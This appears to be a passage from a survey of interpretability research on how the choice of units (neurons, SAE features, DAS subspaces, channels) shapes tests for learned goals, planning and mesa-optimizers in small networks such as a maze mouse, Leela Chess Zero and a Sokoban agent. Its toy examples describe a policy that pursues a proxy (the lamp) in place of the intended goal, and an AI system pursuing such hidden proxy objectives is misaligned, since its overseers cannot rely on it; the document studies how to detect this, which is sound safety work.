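A mouse controlled by a neural network is trained in a world where a lamp always stands next to the cheese, and it learns to go to the lamp. One layer of the network encodes which side the cheese is on (c) and which side the lamp is on (l), with −1 for left and +1 for right. The mouse goes right if l is positive. The layer contains c because the mouse can see the cheese, but no later part of the network uses c.

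A researcher who suspects that the mouse wants cheese looks for a variable that holds the goal's location, and finds this map:

φ(c, l) = (c, l − c)

It is the map from the previous example with k = 1. Suppose the researcher copies the first coordinate from a run with the cheese on the right into a run with the cheese on the left. Converting back gives c = 1 and l = −1 + 2 = 1, so the mouse goes right. The intervention works for every pair of training inputs, so IIA is 100%. It looks as if the researcher has changed the mouse's goal and the mouse has changed course to reach it.

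MEG gives a similar result. In the original coordinates, c scores zero for getting the cheese because it can't affect where the mouse goes, and l scores log 2 ≈ 0.69. In the new coordinates, the first variable equals c on every input but scores 0.69. The scores differ because the test changes one variable while holding the other fixed. In the original coordinates the other variable is l, but in the new ones it is l − c, so changing c also changes l. The effect of changing a unit therefore depends on the other units in the description, even if the unit measures the same quantity.

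This is a version of Hubinger and colleagues' problem of the red doors. Going to the cheese and going to the lamp are the same behaviour on the training inputs, and here the intervention doesn't separate them either. If the researcher moves the lamp away from the cheese, the mouse follows the lamp, but every intervention that changes the cheese's side still sends the mouse to the new side. The interventions fail only when the source and base have the cheese on the same side. They should then send the mouse to the cheese, but they change nothing, and the mouse goes to the lamp. A researcher who tested only interventions that change the goal would still measure an IIA of 100%.

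The first two assumptions of the theorem seem likely to hold in many trained policies. A network whose input includes a goal will often have a direction that separates inputs by the goal's location, whether or not it uses that information, and some direction must influence its actions. A spurious link between the two would resemble the carry example more than the gender rule, because goals and actions are obviously related, so a researcher could not tell from their meanings alone that the link is spurious.

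The third assumption is harder to judge, and the theorem covers only features with two values. A goal in a maze can be in many places, and the right move towards it depends on where the mouse is. A fixed push along one steering direction would send the mouse the same way from every position. So if changing an apparent goal variable redirected the mouse correctly from many positions, that variable would be much harder to explain as a parasite than one that only switches the mouse between left and right.

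## Measured differences between neurons, directions and sparse-autoencoder features

Constructed examples can show that the choice of units affects a test, but not how much it matters in trained networks. Researchers can measure this by changing only the units while keeping the network, the task and the suspected variable fixed. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for four language models. One of its two tracks scores how well different units isolate a variable that a hypothesized algorithm would use. None of these variables is a goal, so the results bear on agent tests only indirectly.

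### One variable in five kinds of unit

The track covers two sets of multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition, facts about cities, and naming the right person in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. In the multiple-choice tasks, the algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the correct option is second in the base question and fourth in the source question, and the two questions use different letters. Copying the position should make the model answer with the base question's fourth letter, whereas copying the letter should make it answer with the letter of the source question's correct option. A unit that holds both the position and the letter will therefore fail the test for position.

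Mueller and colleagues compared five kinds of unit, mostly in the residual stream. The simplest was the whole vector. The next three were selections from the vector's coordinates, from its principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) and from the features of publicly available SAEs. A mask trained using the algorithm's answers chose which of these units to copy. The fifth was a subspace found by DAS, the only method that could build new directions to fit those answers. The table gives the IIA in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, in per cent.

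| Variable | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option (questions about colours) | 91 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 68 |
| Position of the correct option (school science questions) | 84 | 82 | 83 | 67 | 72 |
| Carry in addition | 65 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 45 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 53 |
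| Language of a city | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 | 57 |

DAS did best on every variable here, and SAE features always did worse than plain coordinates. On the multiple-choice tasks, SAE features did worse than even the whole vector. The gaps were smaller elsewhere. In Gemma-2 2B, SAE features beat the coordinates by one point each on continent and language. In GPT-2 Small, where the score was a squared error, DAS, coordinates and principal components scored almost the same at isolating the position of a name (2.20, 2.22 and 2.24).

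In the task about cities, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the intervention targets, and the answers to the other half should stay the same. An intervention that did nothing would therefore be right about half the time, so 57% is a weak result. There are only about 110 colour questions for training and 50 in each test set, so differences of a few points on those questions mean little.

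Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features were no better than neurons, a term they use for the coordinates of any hidden vector. It is surprising that residual coordinates did so well, since the architecture does not favour those axes. Training may partly explain this, because the Adam optimizer seems to make a few residual coordinates special, but the benchmark does not separate this effect from others.

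DAS's lead is also hard to interpret. A search with more freedom will tend to score higher whether or not it finds better units, and linear searches can combine two unrelated directions. For example, DAS had the highest score for the carry variable in Llama, although Mueller and colleagues suspect that the models may have no such variable. An SAE feature exists before anyone names the variable, so a high score for a few SAE features would arguably be stronger evidence than the same score for a DAS subspace.

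The subspace a search finds also depends on the training labels. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) replaced the algorithm's answers with targets measured from the model. The researcher lists the possible answers and states how an intervention should move the model between them, without saying which answer is correct. On the benchmark, this did about as well as the usual labels. On science questions, the resulting subspace tracked the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did. Similarly, a researcher looking for a goal who trains the search on what an ideal cheese-seeker would do could find a subspace that matches the ideal behavior better than the mouse's actual behavior.

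The benchmark also includes a measured case where two variables are merged. The whole vector carries both the position and the letter, so copying it changes both, just as copying a whole layer could change both a goal and a plan. SAE features that capture only part of a variable cause a different error, because the causal model is missing the rest of that variable. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm may then mislabel the remaining variables, as in the thermometer example.

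### Neurons just after a nonlinearity

Most of the coordinates in that comparison were not neurons in the strict sense, since no nonlinearity acts on them individually. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested neurons that are. They asked how many units Llama-3.1 8B needs to choose between singular and plural verbs.

For each kind of unit, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on the verb, kept the top k and replaced all the others with their average activations. The units they kept form a circuit. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, the faithfulness of a circuit is

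(m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m_empty is the preference when every unit has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's full preference. They also did the reverse, replacing only the circuit, to check that the preference then disappeared.

Earlier comparisons between SAE features and neurons used the MLP's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, just after the nonlinearity, and got circuits about 100 times smaller than with the outputs. They attribute this to the activations having a privileged basis, which the outputs lack. SAE features had looked far better than neurons partly because of the earlier choice to use outputs.

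With a standard method for estimating effects, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. When Arora and colleagues switched to a more accurate method, the gap closed, and about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. Comparisons between kinds of unit therefore also depend on how the units are selected. In another example, *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) selects units by matching the pattern of output changes that each unit causes to the pattern the algorithm predicts. In a small recurrent network that adds binary numbers, principal components located the carries better than raw coordinates did, although they had shown no general advantage in the benchmark.

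Researchers can also use neurons to isolate an intermediate step of reasoning. Arora and colleagues asked a version of the same Llama model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the two neurons in the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the group for the general concept of a state did not alter the top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron from another group switched most answers from the capital to the state.

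This matters for mesa-optimizers because a search also has intermediate results, such as the score of each option. But testing one neuron at a time could still split such a result across several units. Even the small Texas group has neurons in two layers, and if either can steer the answer alone, overwriting the other may have little effect.

Unlike neurons, SAE features reconstruct the activations imperfectly, and the difference between the original and the reconstruction forms an error term. Arora and colleagues allowed their SAE circuits to include this term as an extra unit. An agent test that used only the features would miss any part of a goal variable contained in the error term.

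### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs do not find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. If SAEs did find such a set, a larger dictionary would add features that a smaller one had missed and leave the others unchanged, but they argue that this does not happen.

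Leask and colleagues tested the completeness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by stitching, which moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE, so it must have been missing information. To test whether features can be broken down, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. Features of the larger SAE were often combinations of features from a smaller one. Larger SAEs are therefore more complete, but their features are not more basic. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for canonical units by other methods or choose an SAE size that suits the task.

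A constructed example shows how dictionary size could affect MEG. A feature g is 1 if the cheese is on the right and 0 if it is on the left, each with probability ½, and the mouse goes right if g is 1. g scores log 2 ≈ 0.69, like D in the two-basis example.

Now suppose that a larger dictionary replaces g with n features, one for each of n equally common rooms. Each feature is active only when the mouse is in that room and the cheese is on the right, and the mouse goes right if any of them is active. To score one feature, we leave the others as the network computes them. There are three cases:

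- If the cheese is on the left, the feature has to stay off, or the mouse will go the wrong way.
- If the cheese is on the right in the feature's own room, the feature has to be on.
- If the cheese is on the right in another room, the mouse will go right anyway, so both values succeed and the best-fitting policy can only guess.

The case that forces a guess has probability (n − 1)/2n, and each guess costs log 2. So each feature scores

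MEG = log 2 × (1 − (n − 1)/2n) = log 2 × (n + 1)/2n

With two rooms, each feature scores 0.52. With 100 rooms, each scores 0.35, although it is active on only one input in 200. One clearly goal-directed unit has become 100 units that each look about half as goal-directed, but the mouse's behavior has not changed. A researcher who accepted only scores above 0.6 would find a goal variable with the small dictionary and none with the large one.

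Features that combine simpler ones can merge variables. If a feature stands for "cheese on the right while a cat is near", switching it on changes what the network represents about both the cheese and the cat. If the mouse then changes course, researchers cannot tell from this intervention whether it is responding to the cheese or the cat.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues (2025) studied it in *A Is for Absorption*, and Arora and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of learned features. It occurs because training favors SAEs that use few active entries. Suppose a layer represents food on the right by a direction u, and adds a direction w if that food is cheese. Cheese on the right is then u + w. An SAE could reconstruct this with one entry for u and another for w, but a single entry that points along u + w is enough. The SAE therefore uses one fewer active entry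 if its general entry for food on the right stays off whenever the food is cheese.

The general entry is now off when the food is cheese, an exception that a description such as "food on the right" would not mention. If a researcher took this entry for the goal variable, switching it off would redirect the mouse when the food is bread but do nothing when the food is cheese, so the mouse would seem to want every food except cheese.

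### Dictionaries trained again

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features from the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found similar differences in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs.

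SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on total activation were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, even when both were equally sparse. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model really uses.

But 30% of the features can carry more than 30% of the information. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one reappears in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

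They also explain why some features are unstable. In an artificial dataset with known features, some of which occupied a subspace of several dimensions, SAEs recovered the subspace but divided it into different features each time they were trained. This is the rotation problem on a small scale, because the random seed determines which directions an SAE learns for the subspace.

An agent test on individual SAE features could therefore give a different result after the dictionary is retrained, even if the network hasn't changed. The risk is probably smaller for a goal that affects most of what the network does, because the features with the largest effects tend to be stable. It's unclear whether the same holds for a goal that matters only in rare situations, the case that worries Hubinger and colleagues. If the subspace is reproducible, a researcher can treat all of it as one vector-valued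 unit and avoid choosing axes. But as the two-basis example showed, the MEG of such a unit is the same in every basis only if the set of allowed states is too.

Even if a feature is stable across seeds, the network might not use it. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, regardless of how later layers use them. It can pick up structure that comes from the text, some of which would appear even in the activations of a network with random weights. A feature that tracks the location of a reward on every seed might have no effect on behaviour. MEG would then score it zero, but a description based on the inputs that activate it would still make it look like a goal.

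### Variables that need more than one direction

Neurons, principal components and SAE features have a common limitation, which is that each unit is one fixed direction that applies to every input. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, tried a different kind of unit. They divided the residual stream's activations into between 1,000 and 32,000 regions and described each activation h as

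h ≈ μ_k + W_k z

μ_k is the centre of region k, the ten columns of W_k are directions that apply only inside that region, and z measures how far h lies along each one. The regions were fitted without labels, and the benchmark's mask was then used to select among the centres and local directions.

These units scored higher than SAE features on all eight combinations of model and variable that Shafran and colleagues tested. For the continent variable in Gemma-2 2B, their accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 71.7% for SAE features. DAS scored higher than these units on six of the eight combinations. Shafran and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from the original benchmark and measured their own on the validation data, so narrow differences are unreliable, but a gap of 14 points is unlikely to come from this alone.

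They then restricted the mask to the centres of the regions. In Gemma, accuracy for continent, language and country hardly changed (86%, 64% and 59%), but accuracy for the position of the correct option fell from 80% to 39%. Information about a city therefore seems to lie mainly in which region an activation is in, while information about the position of the correct option seems to lie in where the activation is within its region. A goal variable could take either form, and a researcher who used only the centres would miss one that varied inside a region.

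Regions still have the problems of SAE features. Broad concepts such as emotions covered several neighbouring regions, and regions became narrower when there were more of them, so the number of regions affects how finely a variable is split. The directions inside a region are also arbitrary, and only the local subspace they span has a definite meaning. If Q is a rotation, W_kQ describes the region's variation exactly as well as W_k does, because (W_kQ)(W_kQ)ᵀ = W_kW_kᵀ.

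An open competition based on the benchmark provides more direct evidence about nonlinear variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods from one team that added nonlinear functions to DAS. For the country of a city in Llama, the best-layer IIA rose from 64% with ordinary DAS to 78% and 79% with the new methods. For the position of the correct option in the colour questions, it rose only from 91% to 94%. The team tried only the simpler method on the carry, where it matched ordinary DAS at 65%.

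The more complex method adds a small neural network that is active only during training, so its gain may come from a better search. The gain therefore does not show that the model stores a city's country nonlinearly. Arad and colleagues also warn that nonlinear methods can find variables that the model does not contain, and they ask for more controls. The same concern applies to any goal variable that appears only after a researcher allows nonlinear maps.

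Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps make the test uninformative, but they also cite growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the carry might have an "onion representation", a nonlinear code that Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks trained to store sequences. If a network encoded a goal this way, a test limited to directions could miss the agent.

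Some variables need several dimensions even if each dimension is simple. Suppose a network stores the compass direction of its goal as an angle θ, using the two coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). North and south are both zero on the first axis, so a researcher who treats that axis as the goal variable cannot tell them apart. If the goal is north, the layer holds (0, 1). Setting the first coordinate to 1 gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle of points that represent real goals, much like the combined points in Grant and colleagues' disc. To change the goal from north to east, the researcher has to change both coordinates together, to (1, 0).

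## Planners and agents located inside small trained networks

The variables measured so far have been intermediate facts, such as a city's country or the carry in a sum. Researchers have looked for plans and goals mostly in small networks that play simple games. These networks are small enough for one research group to inspect most of their parts. A game also has definite moves, so researchers can compare a supposed plan with what the network does next.

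### A simulated agent at two scales

Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, compared two descriptions of one very small network. The network controls a simulated creature in a world of 16 by 36 units. Blocks fall diagonally, one at a time, and the creature has to catch blocks 3 or 6 units wide and avoid blocks 4 or 5 units wide. It makes the right choice 97.7% of the time. The network has two sensors, two motors and three hidden units, A, B and C, which are on or off and influence one another.

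Earlier work had produced this network by simulated evolution. Albantakis and colleagues rebuilt each hidden unit and motor from 10 to 17 logic gates, which take four small time steps to compute what the original unit computed in one larger step. The creature behaves exactly as before, but its network can now be described at a fine scale, with 72 elements, or at a coarse scale, with seven.

They compared the two descriptions using Φ, a measure from integrated information theory. It is meant to capture how far a system constrains its own past and future as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. The calculation has three steps:

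1. For each group of elements, work out how far its current state narrows down the system's previous and next states.
2. Keep the groups whose joint constraint would be lost if the group were split. Together these constraints form a structure C.
3. Cut the connections from one part of the system to the rest, recalculate C and measure the change.

Φ is the change produced by the least damaging cut:

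Φ = min_Ψ D(C, C_Ψ)

Here Ψ is a cut, C_Ψ is the structure after the cut and D is a distance between structures. Φ is zero if some cut changes nothing, which always happens when one part sends signals to another and receives none back. The sensors and motors therefore fall outside the agent, and a plain feedforward network has a Φ of zero however well it plans.

In the state that Albantakis and colleagues examined, the hidden units had a Φ of 0.213, while the 43 gates that make them up had a Φ of 0.032. The weakest connection was the same in both descriptions, but cutting it affects the constraints of only two gates in the fine description and several of the constraints among A, B and C in the coarse one. The test used the same cuts at both levels, so grouping gates could not raise Φ by hiding a weak connection inside a unit.

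The agent's border is the same in both descriptions, because at either level adding or removing any element would lower Φ. The causes of its actions differ, however. To move left, the agent needs one motor on and the other off. In the fine description, each of these events has a cause, but their combination has no cause of its own. In the coarse description, a joint state of one sensor and two hidden units causes the combination.

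This suggests choosing units at the scale with the highest Φ. The study supports that rule only weakly, because Albantakis and colleagues built the coarse units into the creature themselves. Its 43 gates have almost 9 trillion subsets, so they could not search all of these or all the possible groupings. They acknowledge that an intermediate scale, or a smaller set of gates, might score higher. More promisingly, when they traced the causes of a movement backwards gate by gate, the output gates of the hidden units stood out at every fourth step. Someone who did not know how the creature was built could use such peaks to guess the coarse units.

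Integrated information theory began as a theory of consciousness and is disputed, so a high Φ is not generally accepted as a sign of an agent. Φ also does not measure goals. Swapping the two motors' wires would ruin the creature's performance, but it would not change the Φ of the hidden units in any given state, because the motors send nothing back to those units.

### The location of a goal in a maze

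A network's goal is easier to look for if it has a location in the network's environment. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. In training, the cheese was at the top right of the maze.

Mini and colleagues used channels as their units. A channel in a convolutional network is a grid of numbers laid over the image, and the network calculates every number in the grid with the same weights. Some channels tracked the location of the cheese, and the researchers replaced their activations with activations from another maze where the cheese was somewhere else. If the rest of the network gets the goal's location from these channels, the mouse should go to where the cheese was in the other maze.

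Replacing the channels' activations could redirect the mouse, but not always. When the new activations came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right, where the cheese had been in training. The channels therefore seem to be one influence on the mouse, alongside a habit of going to the top right that they do not control. A researcher who tested for an agent using only these channels and a utility for reaching cheese would miss the habit.

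Larger or smaller units would probably have been less informative. Replacing a whole layer would also have replaced the network's information about the walls, so the mouse's new path would have been hard to interpret. Replacing a single channel might have had little effect, because other channels track the cheese too.

Even if a channel perfectly controlled the mouse's destination, that would not show that the network plans. The network could move the mouse by following a signal that gets stronger near the cheese, choosing each step without representing later ones.

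### Look-ahead in chess

The evidence from chess, by contrast, concerns future moves and not the goal. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that chooses moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They selected puzzles that have a single best line of play, that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and that the network solves.

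Jenner and colleagues used as their unit all of a layer's activations for one square of the board. They overwrote these activations one square at a time and measured how much the odds of the correct move fell. Overwriting the squares that pieces would move to later in the best line had unusually large effects. Along with experiments that disabled individual attention heads, this suggests that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one.

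A square is a fairly coarse unit, since its activations can include a future move along with anything else about that square. The experiment shows that the information there matters, but only a finer unit could separate the future move from the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. They mention learned optimization as a possible risk but do not claim to have found a mesa-optimizer.

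In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, although its look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another. Considering several sequences is closer to search, but a network could represent two lines of play without comparing how good they are.

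*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network finds the correct move but then drops it. The paper attributes this to learned priors (general expectations about which moves are good) overriding the look-ahead. If so, planning inside a network need not determine what the network does. A measure based only on moves, such as MEG, could then miss the planning, while a test on the squares could overstate its influence.

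### Sokoban plans as directions

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups trained networks of the same design to play it by trial and error, with no programmed search or model of the rules. Each network has three layers with 32 channels each. It runs through the layers three times for every move and carries its activations over to the next move.

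The Sokoban network's behaviour suggests planning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that it solved 4.7% more levels when they made it wait six steps before its first move. Without the forced wait, it sometimes walked in a circle early in a level, although every step carries a small penalty. The wait removed about three quarters of these circles, so they seem to be a way of getting more time to compute. But the network could also be using the time to run an elaborate rule of thumb, so both groups examined its internal workings.

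Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used directions in activation space as units. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to predict, from the 32 numbers at each square, which way a box would next leave that square, if at all. Another probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Together, the predictions for all squares look like a route from box to target. The route gets more accurate when the network has extra time, and it tends to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

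To test whether the network uses this information, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short one. Each possible prediction, such as "down" or "never", has a direction w, which they added to the activations g at a square:

g′ = g + w

They added "never" to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The table shows the percentage of times the network then solved the level by the long route, and the percentage when they added random directions of similar size instead.

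| Layer | Player's route, probe directions | Player's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random directions worked fairly often, and their success varied a lot from one set to another. So some of the effect, especially on boxes in the first layer, may come simply from disrupting the short route. Disruption doesn't easily explain the rest. Neither does a parasite feature, because the edits did more than push the next move in some direction. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the network formed a new plan that continued along the long route, including squares they had not edited.

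Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. Their experiments support the first and last conditions well. For evaluation they rely on examples, such as a network that starts with a short route and replaces it with a longer one when a wall turns out to be in the way.

Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on their own network in 2024 and had more success redirecting boxes than the player, the reverse of what Bush and colleagues found. Editing a box's direction sent it in a particular new direction 43.7% of the time, and at least one of the three alternatives worked 77.8% of the time. For the player, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

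The two groups trained separate networks, Bush and colleagues for 250 million steps and Taufeeque and colleagues for 2 billion. But the difference in results probably comes mainly from the situations tested. Bush and colleagues edited the player's route in levels where the player first had to walk to the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues sampled ordinary play, in which the player is often pushing a box. During a push, the box's planned path determines the player's move. In levels built to avoid this, Taufeeque and colleagues could steer the player too.

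The details of the edit also matter. In their network, adding a fixed multiple of a probe's direction made the player move at random. They had to shift the activations only as far as the probe needed to reach a chosen score α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's direction. A researcher who tried only the simpler edit might have concluded that the direction was not the plan.

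### The same plans as channels and kernels

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described the network from the 2024 study in terms of individual channels and the weights between them. They published the work in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

The architecture gives a reason to choose channels. Each layer computes its output as h = o × tanh(c), where the multiplication and the tanh act on each channel separately, so rotating the channels would change what the network computes. This makes the channels a privileged basis. But the part of the network that first processes the image has two layers with no nonlinearity between them, so the axes between these layers are as arbitrary as those of word embeddings. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the two layers' weights together and interpreted the product, which is the same whatever the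 axes. This let them avoid choosing axes, but it works only where the computation is linear.

They inspected all 96 channels. Twenty carry the planned movements of boxes, ten carry those of the player, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. The other 37 include channels for the next action, channels for the locations of targets, and 21 channels that they could not interpret.

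To find out where the network keeps its plan, researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves. Erasing this information from the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

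They also edited channels to make the player take a different action and compared the results with those of the probes.

| Units edited | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Player-movement probe | 20.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Next-action channels, pooled over all squares | 99.7% |

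The two kinds of unit do about equally well for boxes, given an uncertainty of two or three points on each, but the channels do much better for the player. The nearly perfect scores at the bottom provide little evidence about planning, because those channels hold only the decision the network is about to carry out.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse than either single channels or a probe. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained an SAE on the last layer and looked for units that are active when the player takes a given action. They scored the match with F1, which falls if a unit is active at the wrong times or inactive at the right ones. For moving left, the best channel scored 85.1, the probe 85.0 and the best SAE feature 76.2. The SAE also came last for the other three directions. It had helped them notice that the network represents actions, but single channels contained the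 same information.

The 2025 study goes further than the probes mainly by explaining how the network makes its plans. The explanation is based on kernels, the small grids of weights through which a square affects its neighbours. A plan starts at boxes and targets. Some kernels extend the plan by one square in the same direction, and weaker ones make it turn. Negative signals from walls and targets stop it from going too far.

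If a path runs into a wall, the negative signal spreads back along the path and erases it. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activations positive in cases where a plan was about to weaken. This prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in channels that hold more distant moves, and 48.9% of the time in channels that hold the next few moves. They attribute the lower figure partly to those channels also using negative activations for other purposes.

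When a box has two possible routes, both are active at first. The channels for different directions then suppress each other at the square where the routes split, until only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The account also predicted something new. The network, which trained on 10 by 10 levels, failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, and its plans faded with distance in its activations. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plans by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. This would be surprising if the kernels and channels were just a convenient description of the network.

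Four more networks trained from different random seeds also had channels for near and distant moves, and similar kernels for extending plans. An automatic search found 28 to 36 planning channels in each. These channels are much more stable across seeds than the SAE features that Paulo and Belrose compared, as one would expect if the architecture fixes the axes.

### How the choice of units changed the conclusion

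In both accounts of Sokoban, the network stores a plan square by square and builds it from both ends, and changing the plan changes the moves. The directions found with probes are largely weighted sums of path channels.

Two studies of the same network by Taufeeque and colleagues differ on whether it searches. They define a plan as a sequence of intended actions, and a search as considering many plans and picking the one evaluated as best. In 2024, using probes, they reported conclusive evidence of a plan but very little evidence of a search. They had not found multiple plans represented at the same time, or a mechanism for choosing between them. A year later, using channels and kernels, they described both.

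The design of the probes explains much of this. Taufeeque and colleagues trained them to predict what the player and boxes did, so an option that the network considered and rejected counted as an error. They also left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming and routes often compete. Each probe outputs one prediction per square, so if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the prediction covers only the next crossing. The channels represent the two crossings separately, since one group holds moves up to about ten steps ahead and another holds moves up to about fifty.

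Changing the units and studying the weights changed the conclusion from the network having a plan to the network searching among competing plans. The probes had correctly described the winning plan but missed its competitors, so the error was a false negative rather than the detection of an agent that wasn't there.

Channels can also mislead, because the plan for a single direction is spread over several of them, such as the six for pushing boxes down. A researcher who overwrote just one might see little change and conclude that the network had no such plan. The probe would be the better unit for that experiment because it adds up the evidence from all the channels.

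### A plan and the objective behind it

None of this yet shows that the network has an objective. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires a search and an explicitly represented objective that guides the search. Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work settles the existence of agentic mesa-optimizers, citing the network's planning process as the search and its learned value function as the objective. The evidence for the planning process is strong, but the value function is less clear because the network contains two candidates that do not agree.

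One candidate for a value variable is the network's estimate of future reward, a separate output used in training. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could read this estimate from a whole layer with a linear probe, which explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of its variation. They think the probe just counts, indirectly, the squares the player will step on, because each step subtracts 0.1 points. They looked for signs that the estimate assigns values to competing plans and found none.

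The other candidate, the strength of the activations in the path channels, does determine which plan the network follows. According to the 2025 study, this strength does not depend on a plan's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because plans grow one square at a time, so the shorter one tends to be finished first.

So in ordinary levels, "take the shortest route" and "take the route that connects first" lead to the same behaviour, much as "reach a door" and "reach something red" do in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. Taufeeque and colleagues separated the two route rules by writing two partial plans into the network's starting state. One route was 13 squares long and the other was 7, and each plan was missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the longer plan was missing three squares and the shorter plan two, it chose the shorter route.

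This is good evidence that the network does not value short routes as such, even though the training reward favors them. The starting state was artificial, so Grant and colleagues' warning about unnatural activations applies. But the result is also what we would expect from the kernels, so it is less likely to be an accident.

It is harder to say whether the strength of a path is an objective, because the same number also represents the plan. The network has no preference that could be changed while both plans stay as they are. At the square where two routes part, a researcher could describe the strengths of "down" and "right" by their sum and their difference, as with the toy network in the first section, and call the sum the plan and the difference the preference. Reversing the difference does make the network choose the other route, but changing the difference means strengthening one plan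 relative to the other.

So neither description isolates both a plan and an objective. The probes capture the chosen plan but nothing that ranks it against others. The channels also capture the ranking, but in the same variables as the plans. The network has separate channels for the locations of targets, which are the nearest equivalent of the cheese channels in the maze network. They mark where the search should finish. The tendency to connect boxes to targets comes from the kernels, which start and stop paths at both. This tendency is fixed in the weights, so a test that intervenes only on activations cannot vary it.

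Whether this counts as an explicit objective depends on how strictly one reads Hubinger and colleagues' definition. On a loose reading, very simple networks qualify. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post about some of the earliest work in this line of research, describes a network that marks dead ends and works inwards until only the route between two points is left. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points, but adds that the range of goals it can pursue is very limited. The network does not obviously score routes. It is accurate to describe it either as a search that rules out candidates or as a fixed procedure for filling in corridors.

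The Sokoban network is a better candidate, because it holds competing plans and selects one. But it is still far from an agent with preferences about the world in general. *Pacing outside the box*, a post from the same research group, FAR AI, calls the network a mesa-optimizer but says it is unclear whether the network will behave as a utility maximizer.

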